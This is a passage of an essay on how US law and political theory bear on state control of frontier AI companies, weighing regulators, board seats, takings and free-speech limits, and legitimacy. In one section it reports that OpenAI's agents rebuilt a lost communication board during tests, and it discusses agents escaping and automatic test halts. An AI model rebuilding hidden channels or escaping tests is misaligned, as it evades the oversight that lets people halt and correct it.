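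The best argument for a rule that binds all five American developers is that a company can slow its own pace but not anyone else's, as Rosenbacke and colleagues write. Changing who sits on one board doesn't alter this. Even if all five companies had cautious directors, each board would have to guess what the other four would do, while a regulator can impose the same requirement on all five on the same day.

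AI companies face real pressure to keep up with their competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by *The Information* that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, many of them running for years. A company that has promised to pay for so much capacity loses a great deal if it pauses. But OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 and remained a leading developer, so Rosenbacke and colleagues go too far in suggesting that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work.

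The length of the delay matters too. If a competitor needs three months to match a model, a six-week delay leaves *q* close to zero, whereas a year's delay might bring it close to one. The kind of harm also matters. If attackers can learn a new technique from one company's model, they can learn it from a competitor's model too. But a competitor's release doesn't make a company's own agents any more likely to escape during a test, so stopping the test prevents the full harm.

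American law can't do much about developers in China through either regulation or board seats, so foreign competition isn't a reason to prefer board seats. Dario Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and that a global agreement is unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have accepted checks before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. Until something similar exists for AI, foreign competition is a reason to keep delays short and to focus on harms that a foreign release wouldn't cause anyway.

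### Decisions that can't wait

Delay also reduces the value of releasing a safe model. If each week of review takes 2 off the value of a release, a six-week review takes 12 off every model that the regulator approves. With 80% accuracy, the regulator approves half of all models, so the average result falls from 12 to 6. Directors who could decide immediately would then be better as long as *c* stayed below 34.

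But a divided board may also be slow, and boards seldom meet. Freeman and Lazear found that the value of consulting workers depends on how much delay it causes. When OpenAI's agents lost the message board they had used to communicate, they built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Neither a licensing office nor a board meeting is well suited to stopping something like that. An engineer or resident evaluator allowed to halt a test without asking anyone would be faster, and the directors could decide later whether to resume.

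Stock exchanges settle this problem in advance by setting how far prices can fall before trading stops. An AI developer could set similar limits, so that a test ends automatically if an agent reaches an outside network. A regulator could require such limits at every company, and the board could make sure nobody quietly switched them off.

### When two checks are better than one

Suppose a model needs approval from both the regulator and the board, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, 64% of safe models and only 4% of risky ones are approved. The average result is 21.6, compared with 12 for either alone, so adding the board to the regulator is worthwhile if it costs less than 9.6. If both rely on the same misleading report from management, they make the same mistakes, and the second check adds cost without improving the decision.

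A second check is far more valuable when the danger is rare but enormous. If one model in ten is risky and its expected harm is 3,000, a single check with 80% accuracy yields a net benefit of about zero, because the harm from the few risky models that get through cancels out the gains. Two unrelated checks yield about 34. For routine releases, the second check may only block good products.

Putting an official inside the company doesn't guarantee an independent check. Hart and colleagues describe a New Jersey immigration detention center run by a private company, ESMOR. Government officials worked on the premises, but ESMOR told its guards not to share information with them and encouraged the government to reassign an officer who had complained. Some months later, in June 1995, the detainees rioted, and the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The government had also failed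 to enforce contract terms that ESMOR was breaking.

A more efficient combination would require full approval only for companies that haven't earned trust. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models this idea for AI agents that act for users on online platforms. An agent that meets a verifiable risk standard answers to its user, and one that fails answers to the platform. The rule reduced losses in simulations, though the result depends on the values chosen for the simulations. Similarly, a developer whose test results an outside evaluator could reproduce might release models after giving notice, while one whose results couldn't be reproduced would need approval for each release. This would let the regulator's staff focus on the companies that worry it most and give developers a reason to be honest. It would also need an agreed standard for a safe model, which doesn't exist yet.

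## Freedom of association, speech and property

A measure can make AI safer at a reasonable cost and still be illegal or unjust to the people who own and run the companies. The legal and moral objections are separate, because the rights that American courts enforce can differ from those that philosophers defend.

### Choosing one's partners

If ten people pool their savings and work to start a business, they are normally free to decide who joins them and who leads them. A state that adds a director they didn't choose interferes with that freedom, even if the director never wins a vote.

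Robert Nozick gave an uncompromising version of this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received through voluntary exchange, and that being affected by a decision doesn't give anyone a right to vote on it. In his example, four men propose to one woman, and her choice greatly affects them all, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. He applied the same reasoning to factories, arguing that workers who want to control a company can found one or persuade their unions to invest pension money in one.

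The marriage example fits AI badly because a rejected suitor had no right to the marriage, whereas someone killed by a weapon that an AI model helped design had a right to life. Nozick treated dangerous activities separately and let a community forbid them if it compensated the people the ban disadvantaged. His theory can therefore justify stopping a dangerous release, but it provides very little justification for putting a citizen on the board.

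The theory also protects only property that the owner came by justly, and Nozick accepted that past injustice calls for correction. According to the findings in Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, a few "oligarchs" have "essentially stolen" the creative work behind their models. The law professor Ilya Somin replies in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that people whose work was stolen should sue for damages, since giving shares to the government does nothing for them. Somin adds that nearly everything people make draws on inherited knowledge, so the argument could justify confiscating almost anything. Suing can work, as it did for authors who won a settlement from Anthropic, but people whose forum posts went into the models have little chance of doing the same.

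The political theorist Stuart White defends a more limited right in "Freedom of Association and the Right to Exclude" (1997). An association has a strong claim to exclude people whose presence would damage its members' intimacy or shared convictions. Its claim is weaker if exclusion cuts people off from something important, such as work. By this standard, Alphabet's shareholders have a weak claim, because most of them are strangers who can easily sell their shares. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI together over how to develop AI, had a stronger claim, at least until they sold shares to the public. But White was writing about members, and having to accept a leader is arguably a greater imposition than having to accept a member.

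### The corporation as a legal privilege

Another reply is that a corporation is more than a group of people who pooled their money. Robert Dahl argued in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) that a right to own property doesn't include a right to govern other people. A person's right to keep savings or a house doesn't by itself explain why shareholders should govern an enterprise where thousands of other people work.

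David Ciepley argues in "Beyond Public and Private" (2013) that the state may set terms for corporations in return for the protections it grants them by charter, which business partners couldn't create by contract alone. Partners could agree on who manages the business and how to split the profits, but they couldn't, just by agreeing among themselves, stop their personal creditors from seizing the firm's assets or limit what they owe to a stranger whom the firm injures.

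Limited liability is especially valuable to investors in AI. If a model causes $1 trillion of damage, the developer's shareholders can lose their shares but not their other assets, and the victims never agreed to that limit.

Defenders of shareholders' rights can reply that anyone can get a charter by filing a form and paying a fee. The state also issues driving licenses, but it couldn't make drivers give up their freedom of speech to get one. And Delaware and Texas grant the charters, so Congress can't claim to be revising terms it set. Ciepley's argument seems strongest for terms connected to the privilege a charter grants. It can justify compulsory insurance, safety rules and perhaps a veto over dangerous releases, because these protect people outside the company who bear its uninsured losses. It gives the state much less reason to vote on a company's budget or on how its models discuss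 elections.

### Clubs and businesses in American law

American courts protect businesses' freedom of association far less than Nozick would. The leading case concerned the Jaycees, a 295,000-member organization for young businessmen that admitted women only as non-voting members. Minnesota required it to admit them as full members, and the Supreme Court ruled for the state 7–0 in 1984. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion recognized a right of association but held that it wasn't absolute, as Teaching American History's *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* explains. The state had a compelling interest in ending discrimination, and the Jaycees hadn't shown that admitting women as full members would change the group's message.

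O'Connor (1984), in a concurrence in *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* that no other justice joined, reached the same result by different reasoning. She thought courts should first decide whether a group is mainly expressive or commercial. A group that mainly engages in protected expression may choose its members, because that choice defines its voice. A commercial group has "only minimal constitutional protection", and the state may regulate how it recruits members, stockholders or employees if the rule is rationally related to a government goal. She considered the Jaycees commercial, noting that their national officers spent more than 80% of their time on recruitment and that the organization referred to membership as a product.

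In *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that New Jersey couldn't make the Scouts take back a gay assistant scoutmaster. It held that forcing a group to accept an unwanted member is unconstitutional if that person's presence significantly affects the group's ability to advocate its views. In the encyclopedia entry *Roberts v. United States Jaycees*, Bernstein (2009) reads *Dale* as implicitly preferring O'Connor's approach over Brennan's.

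AI developers would probably lose under any of these opinions if they challenged a law requiring worker directors. O'Connor wrote that "An association must choose its market". Although AI developers publish essays about the future of humanity, they have chosen the commercial market, where they earn billions of dollars by selling subscriptions and computing services.

The OpenAI Foundation is a harder case because it is a charity with a declared mission, and government-appointed directors could change what it advocates. It also controls a large business, so a court might still find it mainly commercial. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by adding directors to the operating company's board instead of the Foundation's.

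### Whether a model's behavior is speech

Companies have stronger rights when the state interferes with what they say. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), a California regulator had ordered a utility to put a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes four times a year. The Supreme Court ruled five to three against the regulator. Four of the five justices in the majority reasoned that the order made the company help spread views it disagreed with. The company kept this protection even though it was a heavily regulated monopoly.

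Justice John Paul Stevens objected that the SEC already requires companies to send out their shareholders' proposals. The four justices answered that such rules only divide the use of corporate property between managers and owners. That answer helps the case for worker or public directors, who would mostly argue inside the company. It would help much less if they used their seats to write the company's public statements for the state.

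Developers can also argue that a model's answers are the company's own speech. Their best precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social networks remove and rank posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that platforms "are making expressive choices" when they use their own standards to decide what to show. The Court sent both cases back without a final ruling on whether the laws were valid. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* points out that the majority's reasoning covers moderation under a platform's rules, not feeds that follow users' preferences.

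Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote Kagan needed for a majority, questioned whether any human makes a protected choice when a platform tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to decide what is hateful. In the podcast episode *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, Barthold says he thinks Barrett was wrong and that the First Amendment protects algorithms and AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida wasn't prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide.

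Whether free speech protects a model's behavior from regulation probably depends on the behavior. A developer that trains its model to give balanced answers about abortion makes a decision much like an editor's. When a model finds a flaw in a bank's software, the company isn't expressing an opinion. Courts are therefore likely to uphold a law that requires tests of a model's cyber capabilities and strike down one that dictates its answers about abortion.

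Some ordinary safety rules could also face First Amendment challenges. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they handled hate speech and misinformation, because it compelled them to express views on controversial subjects. The catastrophic risk reports required by SB 53 are more technical, but a developer might try the same argument against them. A license requirement for publishing a model's weights would be more vulnerable, since courts distrust rules that require permission to publish. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but weights have a weaker claim to protection because people can't read them as programmers read code.

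Rules about who controls a company are further removed from speech. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese parent gave up control of the app in the United States. The justices noted that TikTok's lawyers hadn't found any case in which the Court treated "a regulation of corporate control" as a direct regulation of expression. They assumed the First Amendment applied but upheld the law because Congress wanted to keep data about 170 million users from China, regardless of what those users said.

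Congress could give a similar reason, such as preventing cyberattacks, for changing who controls an AI company. But the justices stressed that their holding was narrow and that a foreign adversary was involved. If an ownership bill's sponsors said they wanted models to give better political answers, a court would be far more suspicious. Judge Lin looked past the Pentagon's stated reasons when she ruled that it had retaliated against Anthropic.

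### A tax or a taking?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, but not when it collects taxes. S. 4825 would take half of each company's stock without payment and calls this an excise tax, so whether the bill survives a court challenge could depend on whether judges agree that it is a tax.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2025) developed the idea behind the bill in *Sharing the Algorithm* and argue that Congress's taxing power is broad enough to allow it. They say that issuing new shares dilutes existing ones but doesn't confiscate them, and they cite a 1929 Supreme Court ruling that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. They admit that the largest obstacle is fungibility, or whether units of an asset are interchangeable, as money is. A demand for a specific asset, unlike a demand for money, looks like a taking rather than a tax.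 Investors treat listed shares almost as cash, but no court has tested whether that makes them fungible enough, and OpenAI's shares aren't listed.

Somin considers the bill an obvious taking, whatever Congress calls it. If the label were enough to change that, the government could take over a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord accept a small cable box on her roof, so taking half of a company should certainly count. Somin adds that control is a central part of ownership and that Sanders openly wants it.

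*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) strengthens Somin's position. A federal program had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the growers kept a claim to some of the proceeds. The Court distinguished the oyster case partly because wild oysters had belonged to the state. Maryland's packers could also pay the value of the shells in money, whereas S. 4825 allows payment only in new shares.

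Supporters of the bill can answer that the raisins already belonged to the growers, while the new shares wouldn't exist without the tax. The bill also applies to a whole class of companies and spends the proceeds on the general public, as taxes typically do. But in *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the Court held that a government seizing property to collect a tax may not keep more than the taxpayer owes, and nobody can apply that limit to this bill because it sets no dollar amount owed. A court would more likely than not call the transfer a taking.

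If a court did accept it as a tax, the companies could also argue that it is a "direct" tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes, other than income taxes, among the states by population. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say their tax could be classified as an excise, which is exempt from that rule, but concede that it resembles a property tax in economic effect. Congress couldn't sensibly divide a tax on a few companies by population, so whether the tax counts as an excise could decide the case.

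A legal challenge would also depend on who sues and when. During the 2008 financial crisis, the government took a 79.9% stake in the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. A large shareholder sued over the dilution, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had declined to sue. Under Sanders's bill, the public fund could soon elect most boards, and a board it appointed would be unlikely to sue it. The old board might not be able to sue first, because an 1867 law generally requires taxpayers to pay a tax before challenging it. Shareholders could ask a court to let them sue on the company's behalf, as in a *Caremark* case.

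If they won, the government might have to pay for the shares rather than return them. The bill would then amount to a purchase of up to $7 trillion of stock, which Congress had never agreed to fund.

In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that gave union organizers access to farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court called this access a taking but said that government health and safety inspections generally are not. A rule placing a resident safety evaluator at an AI company should therefore be much easier to defend against a takings claim than the organizers' access was.

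A golden share imposed by statute lies somewhere between an inspection and a seizure. Private shareholders would keep the profits, but the company would have to issue the government a security without payment. Congress could avoid that problem by passing a law that requires the government's consent for the same decisions but creates no share.

Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, favors a golden share and perhaps public-utility regulation, which would let officials supervise AI companies' prices and services. The article draws on William Novak's history of how American legislators extended this kind of regulation from railroads and water companies to hotels, stockyards, ice plants and milk. In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to make ice, but two years later it upheld New York's control of milk prices. Since then,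 states haven't had to prove that an industry is a special kind of business in order to regulate it. Public-utility regulation therefore has a much safer legal basis than a tax paid in shares, although a regulated utility is entitled to a fair return and keeps its right to speak.

### Who may rewrite shareholders' votes

Even where the Constitution allows the government to change who votes in a company, a federal agency needs authority from Congress to do so. In 1988 the SEC adopted a rule that barred stock exchanges from listing a company that had reduced its existing shareholders' voting rights. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990). The court held that Congress had let the SEC regulate disclosure and trading but had left the distribution of votes largely to the states. The SEC therefore couldn't order AI companies to give workers or the public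 a vote unless Congress passed a new law.

States can set governance rules for the companies they charter. An Indiana law let anyone who bought a large block of shares in certain Indiana companies vote those shares only if the other shareholders agreed. In *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three, on the ground that states have long defined voting rights in their own corporations. By the same reasoning, Delaware could require public directors at Anthropic and OpenAI, and its corporation statute lets the state change the rules for existing companies.

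### When a company becomes part of the government

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. A city library generally can't remove a book because officials dislike its politics, but Anthropic can refuse to let Claude write propaganda. An AI company might lose that freedom if a state takes control of it.

Under *Michael A. Lebron, Petitioner v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (Scalia, 1995), a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government created it by special law, did so to pursue governmental goals, and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Michael Lebron, an artist, had sued Amtrak, the passenger railroad, for rejecting his billboard because it was political. Congress had declared that Amtrak wasn't part of the government, but the Court ruled that Congress couldn't decide that question where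 citizens' constitutional rights were at stake.

A company that began as a private business can also meet this test. In 1993, the Virgin Islands government bought all the shares of the West Indian Company, a port business founded in 1912. *Gershwain Sprauve v. West Indian Company Limited* (Chagares, 2015) held that the Constitution applied to the company, so two dismissed employees could pursue constitutional claims. The legislature had made the company a public body, and the government controlled all nine board seats.

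A minority of government directors has not been enough. Chagares lists rulings that Yale, the Red Cross and Freddie Mac were not part of the government:

| Organization | Directors chosen by the government |
|---|---|
| Yale University | 2 of 19 |
| American Red Cross | 8 of 53 |
| Freddie Mac, before its conservatorship | Fewer than a third |

Temporary control has not been enough either. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that Fannie Mae was still private for this purpose during its conservatorship, although the government had by then controlled it for nearly nine years. One or two public directors, or a 90-day AI conservatorship, should therefore leave a developer private.

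The Sanders fund would be a harder case. It would own its shares permanently and its directors would have to pursue public goals, but it would hold 50% of the votes rather than a legal right to appoint a majority of the board, and companies such as Anthropic were not created by a special law. A user who sued such a company could still cite *Dep't of Transp. v. Ass'n of Am. Railroads* (2015), in which the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as governmental because the federal government controlled it in practice, even though Congress had said it was not governmental. If the fund elected the whole board, a court might well treat the company as governmental too.

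The company would then have to justify any limit on what users may say or ask for. It could probably still refuse to help anyone build a biological weapon, because that rule doesn't depend on the user's opinions. It would have much more trouble justifying a model that wrote campaign jokes about one party but not the other, or a ban on a user for extreme views. The government might reply that the model's answers are the government's own speech, so it may choose which opinions they express. That argument would protect the company in court, but it would also let the state legally make the model favor some opinions over others.

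Developers scan users' conversations for signs of cyberattacks and weapons work, which a private company can generally do under its terms of service. If the company were part of the government, constitutional limits on searches would also apply, and a user could argue that the scan was unlawful. Public control could therefore weaken one of the main protections against misuse.

### Germany's answer in 1979

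German companies and employers' associations challenged the 1976 law that gave workers half of the supervisory board seats in large companies. They argued that it violated shareholders' property rights, the freedom of association, the freedom to practise an occupation, and the employers' right to organize independently of trade unions. The German Constitutional Court rejected all of these claims on March 1, 1979.

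On property, the judges began with Germany's constitution, which protects ownership but lets legislators set its limits and requires that its use also serve the public good. They distinguished property that mainly secures personal freedom from shares in a large company, whose use depends on the work of many others. The law reduced shareholders' influence but left their investment intact, and workers still couldn't overrule shareholders who stayed united.

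The claim about freedom of association failed for a similar reason. The judges doubted that a large company, whose shareholders hardly know one another, had much of the personal character that this freedom protects. They left open whether the freedom applied at all, because the law was valid either way. They also found that employers' associations could remain independent with union representatives on the boards of some member companies.

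The Court relied heavily on the chair's casting vote. Because that vote normally favors shareholders, the Court treated the law as giving workers slightly less than equal power, and it expressly declined to decide whether full equality would be constitutional. The ruling therefore supports the six worker seats on a German board of 12 but not Ferreras's two chambers, in which workers could block the owners indefinitely.

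The judges also accepted that nobody could be sure how the law would affect companies. They let Parliament act on a reasonable prediction, but said it might have to correct the law if the prediction proved wrong. An American court wouldn't be bound by the ruling, and the Fifth Amendment has no clause that requires property to serve the public good. But American law protects commercial association so weakly that a law requiring a minority of worker directors would probably be upheld there too.

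### The routes ranked by legal exposure

This ranking estimates how likely a US court is to block each measure or make the government pay compensation for it, from least to most likely. It doesn't measure how wrong each measure would be. It assumes that Congress has passed a clear law, except where a measure relies on an agreement or existing powers.

| Rank | Route | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
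| 1 | Duties on directors and executives | Congress has imposed similar duties since 2002, and they take no property or votes |
| 2 | Conditions that a company accepts | The company has consented, though it could still sue if officials had threatened it over its speech |
| 3 | Tests, audits and incident reports | Courts generally accept safety inspections, but forced statements of opinion are vulnerable |
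| 4 | A minority of worker or public directors | Businesses have little freedom of association and owners keep control, but no American court has ruled on such a law for private companies |
| 5 | Government approval before release | A developer could call it censorship in advance, especially if it wants to publish the weights |
| 6 | A golden share imposed by law | It raises the same objection and adds a property claim, because the company must issue a security for nothing |
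| 7 | Blacklisting and emergency orders | Officials have relied on laws written for other purposes, and courts have disagreed about Anthropic |
| 8 | Half of the shares without payment | It could fail as a taking or an undivided direct tax, and success might turn the company into part of the government |

Punitive or improvised orders rank seventh. An agency's decision to buy another company's model, or to publish a safety standard for all its suppliers, would rank near the top. Presidents can also get shares by bargaining, as Trump did with Intel. Somin thinks bargaining is also open to legal objections, but less obviously unconstitutional than confiscation.

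Congress could avoid the takings and tax problems in the last row by buying the shares at market price. Buying half of the industry would cost trillions of dollars. A stake of 5% or 10% would cost much less, and would also be too small to make a developer part of the government.

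## Legitimacy: who is entitled to a say

A court that upholds a law on AI companies decides only that the government was allowed to pass it. The people who gain power under the law might still have no better claim to that power than Sam Altman or Anthropic's founders have now. Even if they make good decisions, that doesn't show they had the right to make them for other people.

A lack of legitimacy can also weaken a board in practice. In *We need to democratize AI*, the political philosophers Landemore and Tasioulas argue that Altman's supporters could so easily reverse his dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 partly because the board lacked legitimacy. Four people had decided for the whole company and explained themselves only vaguely, and neither employees nor the public could make them say more. They take no position on whether the dismissal was right, but they consider a duty to give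 reasons a basic form of accountability, and they distrust both appointed directors and slow regulators. Their explanation is incomplete, since Altman had no public mandate either and won because staff and investors backed him.

### Everyone whom a decision affects

The broadest argument against private control starts from the premise that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, which Robert Dahl called the principle of affected interests in 1970. A few companies' decisions about AI affect nearly everyone, so on this principle nearly everyone should have a say in them. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes this argument in almost those words.

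The factual premise, that AI companies' decisions affect people who don't use their products, is probably true. A patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used a chatbot. The moral premise, that everyone affected by a decision is entitled to a say in it, is too broad. A price cut at OpenAI affects its competitors' staff, but few people think they should vote on it. Nozick gives the example of a woman with four suitors, who are all affected by her choice of husband but have no right to vote on it. Defenders of the principle can limit it to serious interests, such as life and physical safety. It would then cover the release of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but not the price of a subscription.

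Even the narrower principle doesn't determine who belongs on the electoral roll. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that nobody can list the people a decision affects until someone has made the decision, and concluded that the roll should include everyone the decision might affect. The problem is worse for general-purpose AI. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, note that the affected public keeps changing as people find new uses for a model.

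If nearly everyone is entitled to a say, the existing electorate is the closest practical match to that group, so the argument mainly supports regulation by an elected legislature. It gives some support to public seats on boards, but very little to seats for employees, who are a tiny part of the affected population.

It gives even less support to consultations that the companies run themselves. In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in a "democratic process" for setting AI's rules. The political scientist Henry Farrell objects in *There's a model for democratizing AI*, published in Programmable Mutter, that the results weren't binding and that the suggested topics were ones OpenAI would rather not decide itself, such as when a model should criticize public figures. Anthropic asked 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude. Cohen and Suzor warn that in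 such exercises the company still decides which questions to ask and which answers are feasible.

Farrell thinks the Hollywood actors' strike of 2023 did more for democracy. The studios had wanted permanent rights to AI copies of actors, and the union made them accept a deal that shared some of the gains. On this view, people need organizations strong enough to oppose a company, because most individuals don't know in advance which AI policy would serve them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly criticizes proposals that rely on groups of citizens chosen by lot, because these groups are temporary.

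Cohen and Suzor say that to challenge a company, the public needs the ability to organize, a separation of powers, and information that doesn't come from the company. This is a good objection to treating a citizens' council as enough. The Illinois law only partly meets their standard, because it provides an outside audit but lets only the attorney general go to court over a violation.

### Whether a firm is like a state

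A narrower argument concerns the companies' workers. Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras, who later proposed two chambers for AI companies, argued in 2016 that a firm resembles a state closely enough for democratic principles to apply to it. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson described American employers as governments whose subjects have no vote. Managers give orders, punish disobedience and can sometimes dismiss people for what they do in their free time. Anderson answered the objection that workers can quit by pointing out that a dictatorship is still a dictatorship when its subjects are free to emigrate.

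Dahl had given this argument its most careful form in *A Preface to Economic Democracy*, which can be reduced to three steps:

1. If an association makes binding decisions for its members, and they are about equally qualified to judge them, each member has a right to an equal share of power.
2. Employees are in this position. Dismissal is a severe enough penalty to make a company's rules binding, and employees know more about their company than most citizens know about public affairs.
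3. The owners' property rights don't override the workers' right, because ownership of a company is a legal convention that a democracy may change, not a moral right.

Mayer (2001), in *Robert Dahl and the Right to Workplace Democracy*, attacks the second step. Mayer thinks Dahl and his critics were wrong to argue about how easily people can leave, because the right to a vote depends on how they came under an authority. A town owes its residents a vote even if they could all easily move to the next town. A state claims power over everyone in its territory without asking them, and owes them an equal vote as compensation. An employee, like a novice entering a monastery, chooses to join an organization whose leaders he won't elect. Immigrants differ from employees because a state that lets them in never offers them the option of living there free of its laws.

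Dahl (2001), in *A Right to Workplace Democracy?*, answered that his case rested more on consequences, including efficiency, than Mayer had understood. He also objected that workers without capital or rare skills can't bargain for a vote, so their consent means little. Mayer replied in *A Rejoinder to Robert Dahl* (2001) that he had already accepted this point and gone further than Dahl. He would give workers better choices, for example through a generous welfare state, and perhaps guarantee them a minimum of influence through a system such as codetermination. González-Ricoy (2014), in *The Republican Case for Workplace Democracy*, doubts that better choices can be enough, because workers always lose something by quitting and no contract or labor law can remove a manager's discretion.

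Mayer's argument is the stronger one for AI researchers. More than 700 OpenAI employees could threaten to resign in 2023 because Microsoft had offered to hire them. The complaint about hollow consent fits some of the industry's contractors much better. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labeled violent and abusive text for OpenAI, through an outsourcing company, took home less than $2 an hour. A law modeled on Germany's would give them no vote, because they were not OpenAI employees and worked outside the country where it would apply.

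Mayer was writing about employees, but the point about consent applies even more clearly to shareholders, who chose to buy their shares and can usually sell them. It doesn't apply to the hospital patient, because nobody asked for the patient's consent. Bystanders are more like citizens in this respect than employees are, so Mayer's objection to workplace democracy strengthens the public's claim against an AI company. The comparison is imperfect because a company imposes risks on bystanders rather than rules, and protecting them from harm might satisfy their claim without giving them a vote.

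Mayer also concludes that if a firm becomes a public institution, citizens gain the right to choose its managers but its staff do not, just as police officers don't elect their chief. Anyone who thinks AI is too important for private ownership therefore has a reason to oppose a workers' majority on the board. The justification for one or two worker seats is instead that employees hear about problems early.

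### People whose work trained the models

Models depend on text, images and code that millions of people made and that companies mostly used without asking. If contributing to a product gives people a claim on it, these people have a claim on the models. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws on similar ideas to argue for shared management of data, public audits and local AI councils.

Contributing to a product normally earns payment rather than control. A photographer whose picture appears in a magazine gets a fee but no vote on the next editor. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors followed this pattern, paying roughly $3,000 a work. Writing a novel also gives an author no special stake in whether a new model can attack a power grid, since a neighbor who has never published anything faces the same danger.

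Contributing training data is therefore a much better argument for a share of the proceeds than for votes. A fund of nonvoting stock could pay out such a share, though the payments would not closely match people's contributions. Under Sanders's bill, every American would benefit, including those who never posted anything online, while a Brazilian programmer whose code went into every model would get nothing.

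Paying people doesn't give them any control over the dangers of AI. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues criticize technology companies for using "democratizing" to mean wider access or wider benefits, when someone still has to decide what counts as a benefit. They cite a toy laboratory sold in the 1950s that let American children handle real uranium. It gave the public access to radioactive material but no say over how anyone used it. Similarly, publishing a model's weights gives the public access to the model without a say over its use.

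### The case for leaving it to legislatures

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that AI doesn't create a demand for legitimacy that wider participation would meet, and that such participation would duplicate existing institutions. It would also use resources in ways that lead to injustice, create moral blind spots of its own, and fail to correct the wrongs that concern its supporters. Himmelreich would instead make government agencies and the executive more democratic.

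The strongest of these objections is that public directors would duplicate representation citizens already have. Every adult citizen already has a vote for a legislature that can require tests, ban a release or do nothing. Its laws bind every developer, and voters can replace its members. A public director at Anthropic would represent the same citizens again, with less authority and on only one board. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but a supporter of public directors still has to explain what they would add to a competent regulator.

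Congress has passed no law on frontier models. The best reason not to treat this as public consent is that Congress may not be doing its job. Its inaction might reflect what voters want, but it might also reflect lobbying, or legislators learning about a dangerous model too late. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly, became a top target of the AI industry when he ran for Congress and lost. If companies help choose the legislators, they can't fairly cite the legislature's inaction as proof that the public consents.

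This answer supports measures that help the legislature do its work, such as mandatory disclosure, limits on campaign money and an agency with enough staff. It doesn't directly support public seats, because the same Congress would have to create them. Himmelreich's own proposal has the same implication. Public hearings and written reasons would make a licensing decision more democratic without asking millions of people to study cyber tests.

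### People in other countries

Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If everyone seriously affected by a decision has a claim to a say in it, about 96% of the people with a claim can't vote for Congress, and none of the main American proposals gives them a seat. The argument that compares firms to states would extend a say to foreign employees at most. The claim based on contributing training data includes foreigners in principle, but no American bill would pay them.

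State control could even leave foreigners worse off. In the earlier example, a release earns 100 and does 300 of expected harm. If only a quarter of that harm fell on Americans, directors who answered only to American voters might count 75 of harm against 100 of gain and approve the release, whereas directors who counted everyone's losses would block it. A private company could make the same calculation, but it would have no duty to put one country's citizens first. Anthropic's stated purpose refers to humanity as a whole, although no foreigner can enforce it.

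Europeans have some protection because the EU can keep a model off a market of about 450 million people. Kenya or Peru could pass the same law, but a developer could stop selling there, and an attack that used its model would still reach them. A treaty could give such countries a real say. Until then, Congress could at least require American regulators to count deaths abroad the same as American deaths and to warn other governments about a model that has escaped control. Neither step would give foreigners a vote, and some might reasonably think these steps are not enough.

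### Four questions about state control

The state's claim to speak for the public depends on how it uses its power over a company: who chooses the people in charge, who can remove them, what they have to publish, and what happens when the government wants the models for its own ends. Some forms of state control do no better on these four points than OpenAI's board did in 2023.

| | Who chooses the people in charge | Who can remove them | What the public can see | Protection against a government's own ends |
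|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statute that an agency enforces | Voters choose the legislators; the president and Senate choose the agency's head | Voters and the president | The law, and usually the reasons for an order | Limits in the law, which courts can enforce |
| A secret agreement | The officials who negotiate it and their superiors | Their superiors | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | The company's willingness to refuse |
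| An independent commission, as in Sanders's bill | The president, from lists that congressional leaders write | The president, for misconduct or perhaps at will | How it voted its shares, every quarter | The commissioners' independence |
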